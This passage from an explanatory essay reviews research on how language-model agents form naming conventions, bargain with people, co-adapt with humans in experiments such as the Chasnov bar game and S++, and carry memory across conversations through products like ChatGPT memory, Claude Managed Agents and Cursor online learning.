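In this set-up, in-context adaptation comes much closer to the learning in the evolutionary models. The record of each encounter stays in the agent's prompt for five encounters, even as its partners change. Its influence also spreads, because each agent's choice enters its partner's record. The agents resemble the short-memory agents in O'Connor's simulations. The main difference is that neither side of a naming game can win a larger share, since both earn the same from every letter.

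Flint Ashery and colleagues also recorded how the model Llama 3.1 70B responds to particular memories when there are only two names, Q and M.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| It played Q, its partner M | 95.1% |
| It played M, its partner Q | 0.5% |
| Both played Q | 0.3% |
| Both played M | 99.0% |
| Both played Q, then it played Q and a new partner M | 93.6% |
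| Both played M, then it played M and a new partner Q | 15.9% |

After a match, the agent almost always repeats its name, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. An agent that reverses its choice after one failure looks like a very fast learner. But if every agent followed this rule strictly, the group would never agree on a name. If an agent using M met one using Q, each would switch to the other's name, leaving one of each.

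Agreement therefore has to come from departures from the rule, and these favour M. Suppose two agents meet after one success each, one with M and the other with Q. The Q player will switch to M with a probability of 0.936, and the M player will stay with M with a probability of 0.159, so the expected number of M players rises from 1 to about 1.1. Over many encounters, such small gains push the group towards M.

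The payoffs don't favour M, and agents with no memory choose it about half the time. The preference comes from how the model reacts to its history. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias because it appears only when agents interact.

### Did the models already know the game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that these results may not show conventions emerging. In their view, agreement is trivial if agents keep whatever name last matched. They also argued that the models' training data may have included such experiments, and that the models may be reproducing the known outcome. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game, described repeating a successful choice as the best move and predicted rapid convergence.

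In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argued that the models had misjudged the situation. When asked whether they were facing one player or a whole population, all the models they tested said one player. Sticking to the first successful name would suit a two-player game, but it would prevent agreement in a group because different pairs would settle on different names. In one experiment, a group of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on one name spontaneously moved to another, which would not be expected if they were following a memorised script about stable conventions.

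The reply makes a good case that the agents' encounters determine the outcome, but it does not show that the agents learned during the game how to react to those encounters. A model may well have learned from its training data to repeat a choice after success and switch after failure. Both sides can therefore be right about speed, because the policy could have been there from the start while the group's behaviour changed as the agents' memories did.

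### How much of the speed is a shared starting bias?

If all agents are copies of one model, they can agree quickly without learning anything, because they prefer the same name. Suppose all agents choose names with the same probabilities. In their first encounter, two agents would match 10 per cent of the time if ten names were equally likely, but about 81 per cent of the time if one name had a probability of 90 per cent.

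*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) showed how easily agreement from the start can be mistaken for fast learning. The benchmark included a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters, played by twelve fairly small open-weight models. It recorded a convention once 95 per cent of the last 50 encounters were matches, so it could not detect one before the fiftieth encounter. Six models were recorded as reaching a convention at exactly that encounter. Full records survive for five of the six, and in all five, each of the first twenty encounters was a match on the first name in the list.

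All agents had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program had replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own ordering and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The same five models now needed 75 to 129 encounters to settle on a name, but it was the same name as before. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents shared a preference for the name itself rather than for its place in the list.

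These figures include the 50 encounters that the detection rule requires. If a run counts as a convention at encounter 75, its agents must have matched almost every time since about encounter 25, when each had played about twice. In a run that counts as a convention at encounter 129, each agent had played six or seven times before this matching began. The standard mathematical model of the naming game, in which agents start with no preferences, took a median of 2,076 encounters to reach a convention, or about 173 per agent.

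Some of the remaining speed comes from adjustment, since the agents now had mismatches to resolve, but much of it probably still comes from the shared preference. The process can be unreliable without a common cue. After the shuffle, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

The benchmark has a single author and doesn't cover the most capable models. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so their results don't depend on the order of names. But some of their models showed preferences at the start, and when the researchers offered the whole alphabet, groups always converged on the letter A.

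Copies of a model have preferences in common that people don't share, so how quickly the copies agree with each other is a poor guide to how quickly the model would reach a convention with people.

### Agents that refuse to change

Flint Ashery and colleagues also placed agents that always played a different name in a group that had already agreed on one. When there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to their name. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, the threshold could be estimated for seven models. Two switched when 20 per cent of the group kept using the new name, and five needed 30 per cent or more. In human experiments, the threshold is between 21 and 25 per cent.

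The stubborn agents have a learning speed of zero, but they gain nothing by making the others adapt, because both names earn the same reward. In one run that Bin Tareaf describes, six of them converted the other 18 within 162 encounters.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) separated a model's policy from the changing state of a group more completely. They first made a table of how likely a model was to choose each of two words, given every possible memory of five encounters. Each encounter can take four forms, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible memories. They then simulated large groups whose agents drew their choices from this table, and the results closely matched those of groups running the actual models.

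For very large groups, they describe the process with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose old memory is replaced, and the second counts those whose new memory is k. The policy enters through P and never changes. Unlike the replicator equations, this equation has no rate r for how fast a group learns. A group's speed depends on how often its agents meet, how much they remember and how the policy uses what they remember.

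The same general pattern appeared across eleven pairs of words and four models. In small groups, the word the agents settled on often depended on chance. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", for example, the share of groups settling on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups examined to 100 per cent in the largest.

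Copies of one model with separate memories act like a large population, in which chance averages out. But they share one policy, so a large group will reliably end up wherever that policy leads.

### Does a model respond to what a bargain pays?

Bin Tareaf also tested how payoffs affect models in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but in one version it gave the responder 40 points. A responder who cares about points should then reject offers below 40 and accept those above.

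Only one of the twelve models did this reliably. Two others raised the lowest offer they would accept, but not by enough, and two lowered it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even offers of 10 when rejecting would have paid 40. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers of up to 30 in the new version but accepted 33 and 37, as if following the usual human standard of about a third. In the naming game, rewarding mismatches instead of matches did not reverse the tendency to form conventions.

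If a model barely reacts to payoffs written in its instructions, its adjustments during a conversation will not track them closely either, which corresponds to weak selection in the evolutionary models. However, the only model that chose correctly was also the only one trained to reason, so stronger reasoning models may respond much better.

### Who concedes more in bargaining?

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a trading game. Groups of three traded coloured chips, which each member valued differently, over nine turns. With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the highest possible total gain and language models up to 62 per cent. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave the other side a large share of the gain, and these were usually accepted, while people proposed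 more even splits and were rejected more often.

Programs that the researchers wrote for the game did best, with 74 to 80 per cent. These programs made demanding offers and ruled out any valuation that an acceptance or rejection contradicted. People played only with people, models with models and programs with programs, so the results don't show who would get more if a person traded with a model.

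*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 conquest games between people and newer models. In each game, one person played against three AI agents and could make private, non-binding deals with them. People reached a deal in 83.5 per cent of their negotiations according to the results section, though the introduction gives 73.5 per cent. AI agents in matching games without a person reached a deal in 94 per cent. People promised military support in about 6 of every 100 deals, compared with 38 for the agents. People also won 41.5 per cent of their games, while the average agent in the same starting positions won 22 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won about as often as people did, even though it accepted 80 per cent of deals without a counter-offer.

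Both studies measure how each side bargains rather than how quickly it changes. But if most AI agents yield at first while most people insist, the speed of adaptation may hardly matter, because the two sides start close to the convention that favours people.

Such a starting point is easy to change. When O'Neill and colleagues instructed the agents to negotiate more aggressively, the agents' win rate over a larger set of games rose from 22.2 to 30.9 per cent. The model's weights stayed the same, but every agent with the new instructions had a new policy from its first move. The researchers did the learning here, by comparing how people and agents bargained and then rewriting the prompt.

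### Adjusting to one particular person

Conversation partners often settle on their own name for something. One person may describe an abstract shape as "the one like a kneeling monk", and after a few rounds both just say "the monk". Psychologists call this a conceptual pact and study it with repeated reference games, in which one partner describes a picture and the other has to find it. The game also tests whether an AI model can adapt to somebody who doesn't share its habits.

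The evidence from models playing with each other is mixed. In an experiment by Zhao and Conwell that *TRACE* (2026) summarises, pairs of people improved from 78 to 96 per cent accuracy over six rounds, while pairs of five leading models formed no comparable conventions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, pairs of models did improve. Partners there took turns giving the descriptions, whereas one partner gave them all in an earlier study where pairs of models failed. Agents can also do well in these games without forming a pact, according to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026).

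In the experiment where pairs of people and pairs of models both improved, pairs of one person and one model did poorly. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that they still did poorly when the researchers prompted the model to be as brief as a person. This is probably because two copies of a model default to the same descriptions, as they do to the same letters in a naming game. With a person, the model has to learn what that person understands, and the models in these experiments did so slowly or not at all.

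Training can make a model adapt faster within a conversation, even if the model carries nothing over from one listener to the next. Ordinary models keep their messages about equally long throughout a game, while people shorten theirs as they come to understand each other. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a model trained in simulated games to be both understood and brief. With human listeners, it shortened its messages by 41 per cent over a game, and its success rose by 16 per cent. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that training on ordinary human conversations also helps, even without practice at the game.

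## What happened when experimenters varied a machine's speed against human players?

A language model has no setting that fixes how fast it adapts. With a simpler program, an experimenter can choose the speed, keep everything else the same and see how people respond. Researchers at the University of Washington did this with a game in which a person and a program each control a number.

### Two possible outcomes of one game

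Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked people to keep a bar on a screen as small as possible. The participant moved a cursor between −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and the bar grew or shrank. Its height depended on the cursor's position, h, but also on a number m that a program controlled and the participant could not see. The program had a cost of its own to keep low:

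person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost reaches its minimum of zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's does so when h and m are both 0. The players therefore have different objectives, but they aren't direct opponents.

In the Nash outcome, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. The machine's cost is lowest at m = h for any given h, and the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15 for any given m. Both conditions hold only when h and m are −0.2.

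In the human-led Stackelberg outcome, the person in effect chooses first and the machine responds. Because the machine's best reply is m = h, the person's choice sets both numbers. The person's cost is then (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. That minimum is 0.080, compared with 0.144 in the Nash outcome, while the machine's cost is 0.020 in both.

### Seven speeds

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its number 60 times a second by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers a cost. In this game, the rule amounts to

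new m = m + α(h − m)

so α is the share of the gap between m and h that the machine closes at each step. Chasnov and colleagues used seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At 0.003, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap, and at 1 it copies the cursor immediately. Each of the 20 participants played two 40-second trials at every speed, in random order.

When the machine's speed, α, was 0, people's positions were close to the Nash outcome. As the machine became faster, people did better and their positions moved towards the human-led Stackelberg outcome. At the highest speed, their positions were statistically indistinguishable from that outcome.

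For example, suppose both numbers are −0.2 and the person moves the cursor to −0.1. The person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149 before the machine responds, then falls to 0.116 once the machine has also moved to −0.1. If the machine takes several seconds to follow, the person first sees the bar grow and may well turn back. If it follows at once, the person only sees the bar shrink and has a reason to keep going, up to 0.2.

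With α = 0, the machine did not adapt at all, and the experimenters had fixed its number at −0.2, the Nash value. As in the insist/yield game, being unable to change helps a player only if its fixed choice is a good one. According to the cost functions, a machine fixed at −0.08 would lead the person to choose −0.16, and its own cost would be 0.016, less than in the Nash outcome. A machine fixed at 0.7 would let the person reach a cost of zero, while its own cost would rise to 0.185.

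### Why the machine's rate was not enough by itself

The result also depends on how people learn. Suppose the person used gradient descent too, and at each moment treated the machine's number as fixed:

new h = h − β(h − m/3 + 2/15)

Here β is the person's own rate. The two numbers stop changing only at the Nash outcome, where h = m/3 − 2/15 and m = h. The rates α and β affect how the players get there but not where they end up. Chasnov and colleagues point out that their result would not have occurred if people had adjusted this way. People must have judged their moves partly by what happened after the machine had responded.

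The researchers reproduced the shift with a simulated person who makes a small trial move, waits while the machine takes many steps, and then compares the costs. Participants plausibly learned this way, but other ways of learning might lead to the same positions. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, raises a similar objection to an experiment by Madduri and colleagues on an interface controlled by muscle signals. Madduri and colleagues found that the learning rate of the decoder, the program that interprets the signals, affected both performance and the user's behaviour. Waggoner argues that their method describes how the user and decoder behave together, but does not in general identify how the user adapts.

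### Showing people more of their costs

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with one or two numbers on each side. They used 25-second trials and five values of α: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Thirty people played each version.

In three versions, participants saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. As the machine became faster, the outcome again moved from Nash to Stackelberg and the person's cost fell. For each of the person's numbers, the Nash outcome was −0.25 and the Stackelberg outcome was +0.25. People's numbers were near −0.25 when α was 0.001, near 0 when it was 0.01, and near +0.25 when it was 0.1.

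The fourth version instead showed a small map around the cursor, shaded to indicate what the person's cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's numbers stayed the same. With the map, people's positions shifted towards the Nash outcome, and their cost rose at the middle speed instead of falling steadily.

More information can therefore lead to a worse result. The map is accurate only while the machine does not move, and it shows exactly the information a simple gradient learner would use. People who follow it move towards the Nash outcome, even when the machine's responses would make another direction better. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they could not anticipate the machine, and relied on their current cost when it responded quickly.

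The machine may have adapted more slowly with the map than with the circle, because the researchers took 24 samples a second with the map and 60 with the circle. If the machine updated once per sample, as their published algorithm indicates, the same α made it two and a half times slower in real time with the map, which could also have pushed people towards the Nash outcome.

The machine's own cost was lowest at a middle speed, where it came close to zero with the circle display. This is probably a result of the design, which put the machine's ideal point halfway between the Nash and Stackelberg outcomes, so people's positions passed near it as the machine's speed increased. The result is therefore only weak evidence that moderate speed is generally best.

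Isa and colleagues also simulated a much larger game, with 64 numbers for the person and 128 for the machine. They kept the simulated person's rate at 0.01 and set the machine's to 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. The slowest machine led to the Nash outcome and the fastest to the Stackelberg outcome, even though the fastest machine's rate equalled the person's. But the simulated person let the machine make ten adjustments before judging each trial move. The outcome seems to depend on how far the machine has responded by the time the person judges a move, which the two rates alone do not determine.

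### Changing the rule instead of the reaction

In their other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues let the machine revise its policy. Within a trial, it still responded to the cursor at once, following the rule m = Lh, where h is the cursor position and m is the machine's action. When L is 1, the machine copies the cursor, like the fastest machine in the first experiment. The machine could change L after every two 20-second trials, so it reacted 60 times a second but revised its rule only once per 40 seconds of play, or 2,400 times less often.

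In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own cost in the two trials, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered that cost. If the person responds as well as possible to a slope L, they choose

h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75)

When the slope L is 1, the person's best choice is 0.2. If the machine raises L to 1.1, the person moves to about 0.23 and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.026, so the machine lowers L. It can keep lowering L until it reaches 5/11, or about 0.45. The machine then follows the cursor so weakly that the person no longer gains by pulling it to the right. The person's best choice becomes 0, where the machine's cost is zero.

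The 20 participants in this experiment moved towards that point over ten revisions. Their final positions did not differ significantly from it, although the machine's slope had not quite reached the predicted value. The result was similar when the machine started with a slope of 0. In another version, the machine steered 18 people towards nine different targets. The machine observed only how its own cost changed and never estimated the person's costs.

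The second experiment shows that a machine does not necessarily gain by changing its policy slowly. The machine again revised its slope every two trials, but it used the trials to estimate how the person reacted to its number and then chose the best reply to that reaction. It did not account for how the new slope would change the person's reaction. Both policies moved towards a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side correctly predicts how the other reacts, and this left the machine worse off.

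The table gives the predicted outcomes and the costs that follow from them.

| Outcome | What leads to it | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Machine fixed at −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | Machine copies the cursor at once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | Machine replies to the person's estimated reaction | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
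| Machine's optimum | Machine compares its own costs under different slopes | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

When a machine reacts quickly under a fixed rule, the person can lead by trying different moves, seeing how the machine replies and choosing the move with the best result. In the third experiment, the machine leads by revising its rule slowly. It keeps each rule in place long enough for the person to adapt, then evaluates the rule by its cost after that adaptation. The machine gained at the person's expense compared with the Stackelberg outcome, where the third experiment began, but the person's predicted cost was still lower than in the Nash outcome.

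Participants had little chance to resist, because they couldn't see the machine's number and were told only to keep the bar small. A person who knew what the machine was doing could respond badly on purpose whenever it lowered the slope, so that lowering it no longer helped the machine. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who reasoned about policies could reduce the machine's advantage, though the machine could then move to a higher level of reasoning too. Designers can also use such methods to benefit the person. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) presents an algorithm for a repeated game that reaches the person's best outcome.

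These experiments did not involve language models, but a model that adjusts within a conversation while its policy stays fixed is roughly like the machine that copies the cursor. Someone who compares the model's bargaining results under two sets of instructions and keeps the better set is doing what the machine did in the third experiment. The machine's change to its rule carried over into later trials and responded to the game's payoffs, so it passes two of the three tests for adaptation that moves a convention. The third test is whether the change spreads through a group, which it could not do because each game had only one person and one machine.

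### Programs quick enough to play people

The bar game has no rival conventions, so each speed leads to one predicted outcome, while in the insist/yield game speed affects which of two stable outcomes the players reach. People and programs can also play games with rival conventions, but for a long time few programs learned quickly enough to do so. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) estimated that people will reasonably endure at most about 100 rounds, while many programs needed thousands to learn.

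The experimenters had eight learning programs play copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Only one, S++, learned to cooperate within 100 rounds. Two others settled on mutual defection in that time, and the other five were still earning about as much as random players. S++ chooses among ready-made strategies, some of which demand the better share while others propose a compromise. It is probably quick largely because it doesn't have to discover a strategy from scratch.

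Fifty-eight people, nearly all of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, then played four games of at least 50 rounds. Their partners were other people, S++, an older learning program and a simple program that mostly copied its partner's last move. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had. S++ earned about as much against people as people did against each other, and the older program earned less.

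One of the games was Chicken, which has the same structure as the insist/yield game. A player who insisted against a yielder got 1 and the yielder got 0.33, while two yielders got 0.84 each and two insisters got nothing. Insisting is therefore the better choice when fewer than about 33 per cent of the other side insist, which is almost the same threshold as at k = 1.5, where the replicator equations predict an advantage for the slower group. The experiment can't confirm that advantage, because it compared different programs rather than one program at different speeds. But S++ did begin by trying to get the better share, and when two copies played each other, they compromised only after both had failed to get it, sometimes after more than 50 rounds.

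### A stubborn program among learners

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 programs in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. One of them, Bully, commits to the better share and leaves its partner to adapt. As the games got longer, its rank by average earnings rose from third to second to first, while its rank by worst-case results fell from seventh to thirteenth to twentieth. A program that does not give way gains when its partners learn to accept less and does badly when they do not.

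S++ combined both kinds of behaviour. Against Bully, it learned to accept the smaller share. Against a less capable learning program in Chicken, it insisted until the other program gave way, so it earned more. An earlier version, called S, did not consistently achieve this. The difference was a rule that makes S++ ignore strategies that seem unable to pay as much as it aspires to. It updates this aspiration as follows:

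new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over the last m rounds

Crandall and colleagues call λ the learning rate, but a value closer to 1 means a slower change in the aspiration, which is the payoff S++ aims for. Suppose S++ starts with an aspiration of 0.84 per round and keeps getting 0.33. After ten rounds, its aspiration is about 0.51 if λ is 0.9, and 0.79 if λ is 0.99. With the higher value, S++ can still switch strategies every few rounds while its aspiration falls slowly.

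Speed alone did not establish cooperation with people. S++ and its human partners chose the mutually cooperative solution in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version of S++ that can send and interpret simple messages, such as a proposal for the next round. The messages were free and non-binding. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Messages also helped pairs start cooperating sooner, although a sizeable share of people broke some of their promises.

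*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that, without messages, S# cooperated much better with copies of itself than with people. This was probably partly because many people stopped cooperating after cooperation had begun, while S# usually kept to an arrangement once it was working. When people occasionally broke an arrangement, it almost always cost them money, so here the side that changed its behaviour more often did worse.

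### Language models against people

More recent studies with language models mostly measure speed instead of setting it. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) tracked the success and hesitation of people, language models and computer-use agents over 110 cards of a game in which players had to coordinate their timing. Only people's success rate rose consistently with all five kinds of partner, although the rise was statistically significant, or nearly so, with only two. Of the AI players, only GPT-5.6-luna, used as a computer-use agent, became both faster and more successful. Most of the others became either more successful but slower, or faster but less successful.

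A model that responds sooner to each card has not necessarily learned more about its partner, so a drop in hesitation time is a poor substitute for α. In a small study, Singh and colleagues counted rounds instead. People needed 4.9 rounds to recover when their opponent was an AI, slightly fewer than against a program that switched strategy once. This shows how quickly people adjusted to particular opponents, but not how a faster or slower opponent would change the result.

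An experimenter could come closer to the bar game by varying how many past rounds a model's prompt contains, which would change how strongly the model reacts to each move. The experimenter could separately revise the model's instructions every few games, based on its earnings. If people treated a language model as they treated the machine in the bar game, a model with quick reactions and fixed instructions would tend to benefit the person, while regular revision would tend to benefit the model's operator. Nobody appears to have tested this with people.

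## What does an AI agent carry over from one conversation to the next?

A frozen model, a deployed model whose weights do not change, starts every conversation in the same state. An agent can still carry something forward before its developer trains a replacement model, through persistent memory or online learning. With persistent memory, a program stores notes or records from a conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones. In online learning, people's reactions to the model change its weights, sometimes within hours.

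### How old conversations get back in front of the model

ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it works. In the first version, ChatGPT wrote short notes during a conversation, mostly when the user asked it to. The notes went out of date, and nothing else carried over to later conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through a user's past chats and condenses them into a current description of that user. In 2026, a stronger version became the basis of the whole memory system. It also revises old entries, so a note about a coming trip to Singapore later becomes a note about a past one.

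According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant material when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's whole history for every reply. It can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as email. The selected material is added to the text the model reads, so the model adapts to it in context, as it does to the record of past rounds in a repeated game.

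Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers memory to companies that build their own agents. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory store as a set of files that an agent reads and edits with its ordinary tools. The company can add instructions for using the store, which the agent sees along with the store's name and description, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Agents can write to a store by default, but the company can make it read-only. A company could therefore have an agent record the lowest price each customer has accepted, or prevent it from recording anything.

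### One customer or all of them

ChatGPT's memory is normally tied to a single user's account. Users can use a temporary chat, which creates no memories, and some workspaces let members limit memory to one project.

Suppose a seller's agent has a private memory for each customer. One regular customer gets a discount after refusing twice, and the agent records this. Next time, the agent may offer that customer the discount right away. The convention between these two has changed, but the agent still offers every other customer the usual price.

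The agents in O'Connor's simulations applied what they remembered to whichever member of the other group they met next. An AI agent that keeps a separate memory for each person uses what it learned from one person only with that person. It could form a different convention with each of a million customers and still treat a new customer as it would have on the day it was released.

Agents can also share memory stores. In Anthropic's example, a company has one read-only store for the whole organisation and, for each user, a separate store that agents can edit. The organisation's rules are then available in every conversation, while what an agent learns from one user stays in that user's store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that can connect the two kinds of store. It reviews past sessions and memory stores for patterns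 that no single agent could see, such as recurring mistakes or preferences shared across a team. It then updates the memory automatically or waits for a person to approve the changes.

A shared note can spread a habit much faster than imitation does. In the Moran process, which can model imitation as one member changing at a time, a habit needs at least 99 replacements to spread from one member to all of a group of 100. If 100 agents read the same note, one edit can change what all of them offer in their next sessions. Sharing a note also makes the agents less independent, so they count as closer to one individual than to a population.

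Adaptation that moves a convention has to last, spread to the rest of the group and respond to the payoffs from bargaining. Persistent memory lasts, because a note stays until someone deletes it or the system revises it. It spreads only if the store is shared, and whether it responds to payoffs depends on what goes into the notes. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current, none of which measures how well a negotiation went. Anthropic's process is closer to learning from results. Harvey, which uses Anthropic's agents for legal work, found in its own tests that they completed about six times as many tasks once they could remember workarounds between sessions. A company could apply the same process to prices, but it would have to record the outcomes of its deals.

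What one person tells ChatGPT may also reach other users more slowly, through model training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has opted out. By default, it does not train on content from business workspaces, so a deal that a company negotiates there would not normally influence later models.

### Do longer memories make agents steadier?

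In Young's theorem on bargaining, the side with the longer record does better because a few unusual encounters are less likely to change its mind. Several experiments from 2026 varied how much history language-model agents could see. Most gave the agents a plain list of recent rounds rather than selected notes, so they only approximate the memory of a commercial product.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a naming game with 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three neighbours in a fixed network. In each of 1,600 rounds, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters. Depending on the run, agents could see their last two, five or ten encounters. The researchers tested eight networks. In the four they call decentralised, any agent was only a few steps from any other. In the four centralised networks, agents formed clusters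 or depended on a few members to connect them. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for 432 runs in all.

| Type of network | Encounters remembered | Matches in the last 50 rounds | Rounds until the group settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

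A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use no longer exceeded its final level, even if several remained. With longer memories, the centralised networks settled quickly, but different clusters settled on different letters. In both types of network, longer memory left more rival letters in use.

The agents' choices help to explain this. They mostly followed a rule called fictitious play, choosing the letter that their remembered partners had used most often. Suppose an agent that follows this rule strictly has only met partners who use P and now meets only partners who use R. It switches to R after two encounters if it remembers two, three if it remembers five, and six if it remembers ten. A longer memory therefore makes each agent steadier, as Young's reasoning suggests. But steadier agents also keep following their own neighbours' past choices for longer, which makes it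 harder for the whole group to agree.

The rule does not seem specific to one model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which chose the same letter as Gemini in 95 and 94 per cent of cases, respectively.

Longer memory can reduce cooperation when agents are tempted to exploit each other. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games in which cooperation is better in the long run but each player can gain by defecting. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as agents saw more past rounds. In the other ten, the agents cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time at every memory length. In one of the largest declines, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds of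 the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, and in 21 per cent when it saw 80.

Liu and colleagues propose that one defection provokes another, and both stay in a long record for many rounds, so the agents see a history full of defections and continue the pattern. To test this, they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length. Much of the cooperation returned, so the content of the memory mattered as well as its length.

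Longer records also made play more rigid within a game but much more variable from one game to the next. Each setting was run only three times, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result suggests that a long memory can keep a pair repeating whatever happened early on, whether good or bad for them.

*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports a similar decline among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Even a very short memory sharply reduced cooperation. With longer memories, the agents described the past more negatively in their written reasoning.

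These results show a weakness in treating a language model's memory like memory in Young's model, where a longer record is just a larger sample. A language model's training also affects how it interprets the record, so a longer record may change its attitude as well as its estimate. None of these experiments had two groups compete over an unequal split, so they can't show which side would gain from remembering more.

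An agent may do better by keeping its own notes than by seeing more past rounds. In a game described in *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), one agent sent coded messages about objects, and its partner guessed which object each message meant. They had to invent the code as they played. With 64 possible messages, agents that saw only recent rounds were right about half the time or less, whether they saw 5, 10, 20 or 40 of them. Agents that also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words were right 94 per cent of the time while seeing only ten rounds. Each of these results comes from a single run. Over three runs with 20 visible rounds, agents averaged 76 per cent with a notebook and 58 per cent without.

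Notebooks did not always keep the agents consistent. Some senders reassigned an established code to a different object, so what their partners had learned no longer helped. Agents that kept a list of ten separate entries did worse still in another version of the game, because old and conflicting entries piled up. A shared board, on which a program recorded successful codes for both players, worked fastest in that version. Pairs using it were right 72 per cent of the time in the first 50 rounds, against 55 per cent with private notebooks and 40 per cent with neither.

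### Learning from every user at once

With online learning, experience from one conversation can change the model that everyone uses. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of how it does this.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests what a programmer might type next. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or ignore its suggestions. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a reward more likely. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is

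0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to

the average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model would do a in that state. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes a more likely. A positive reward moves them in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

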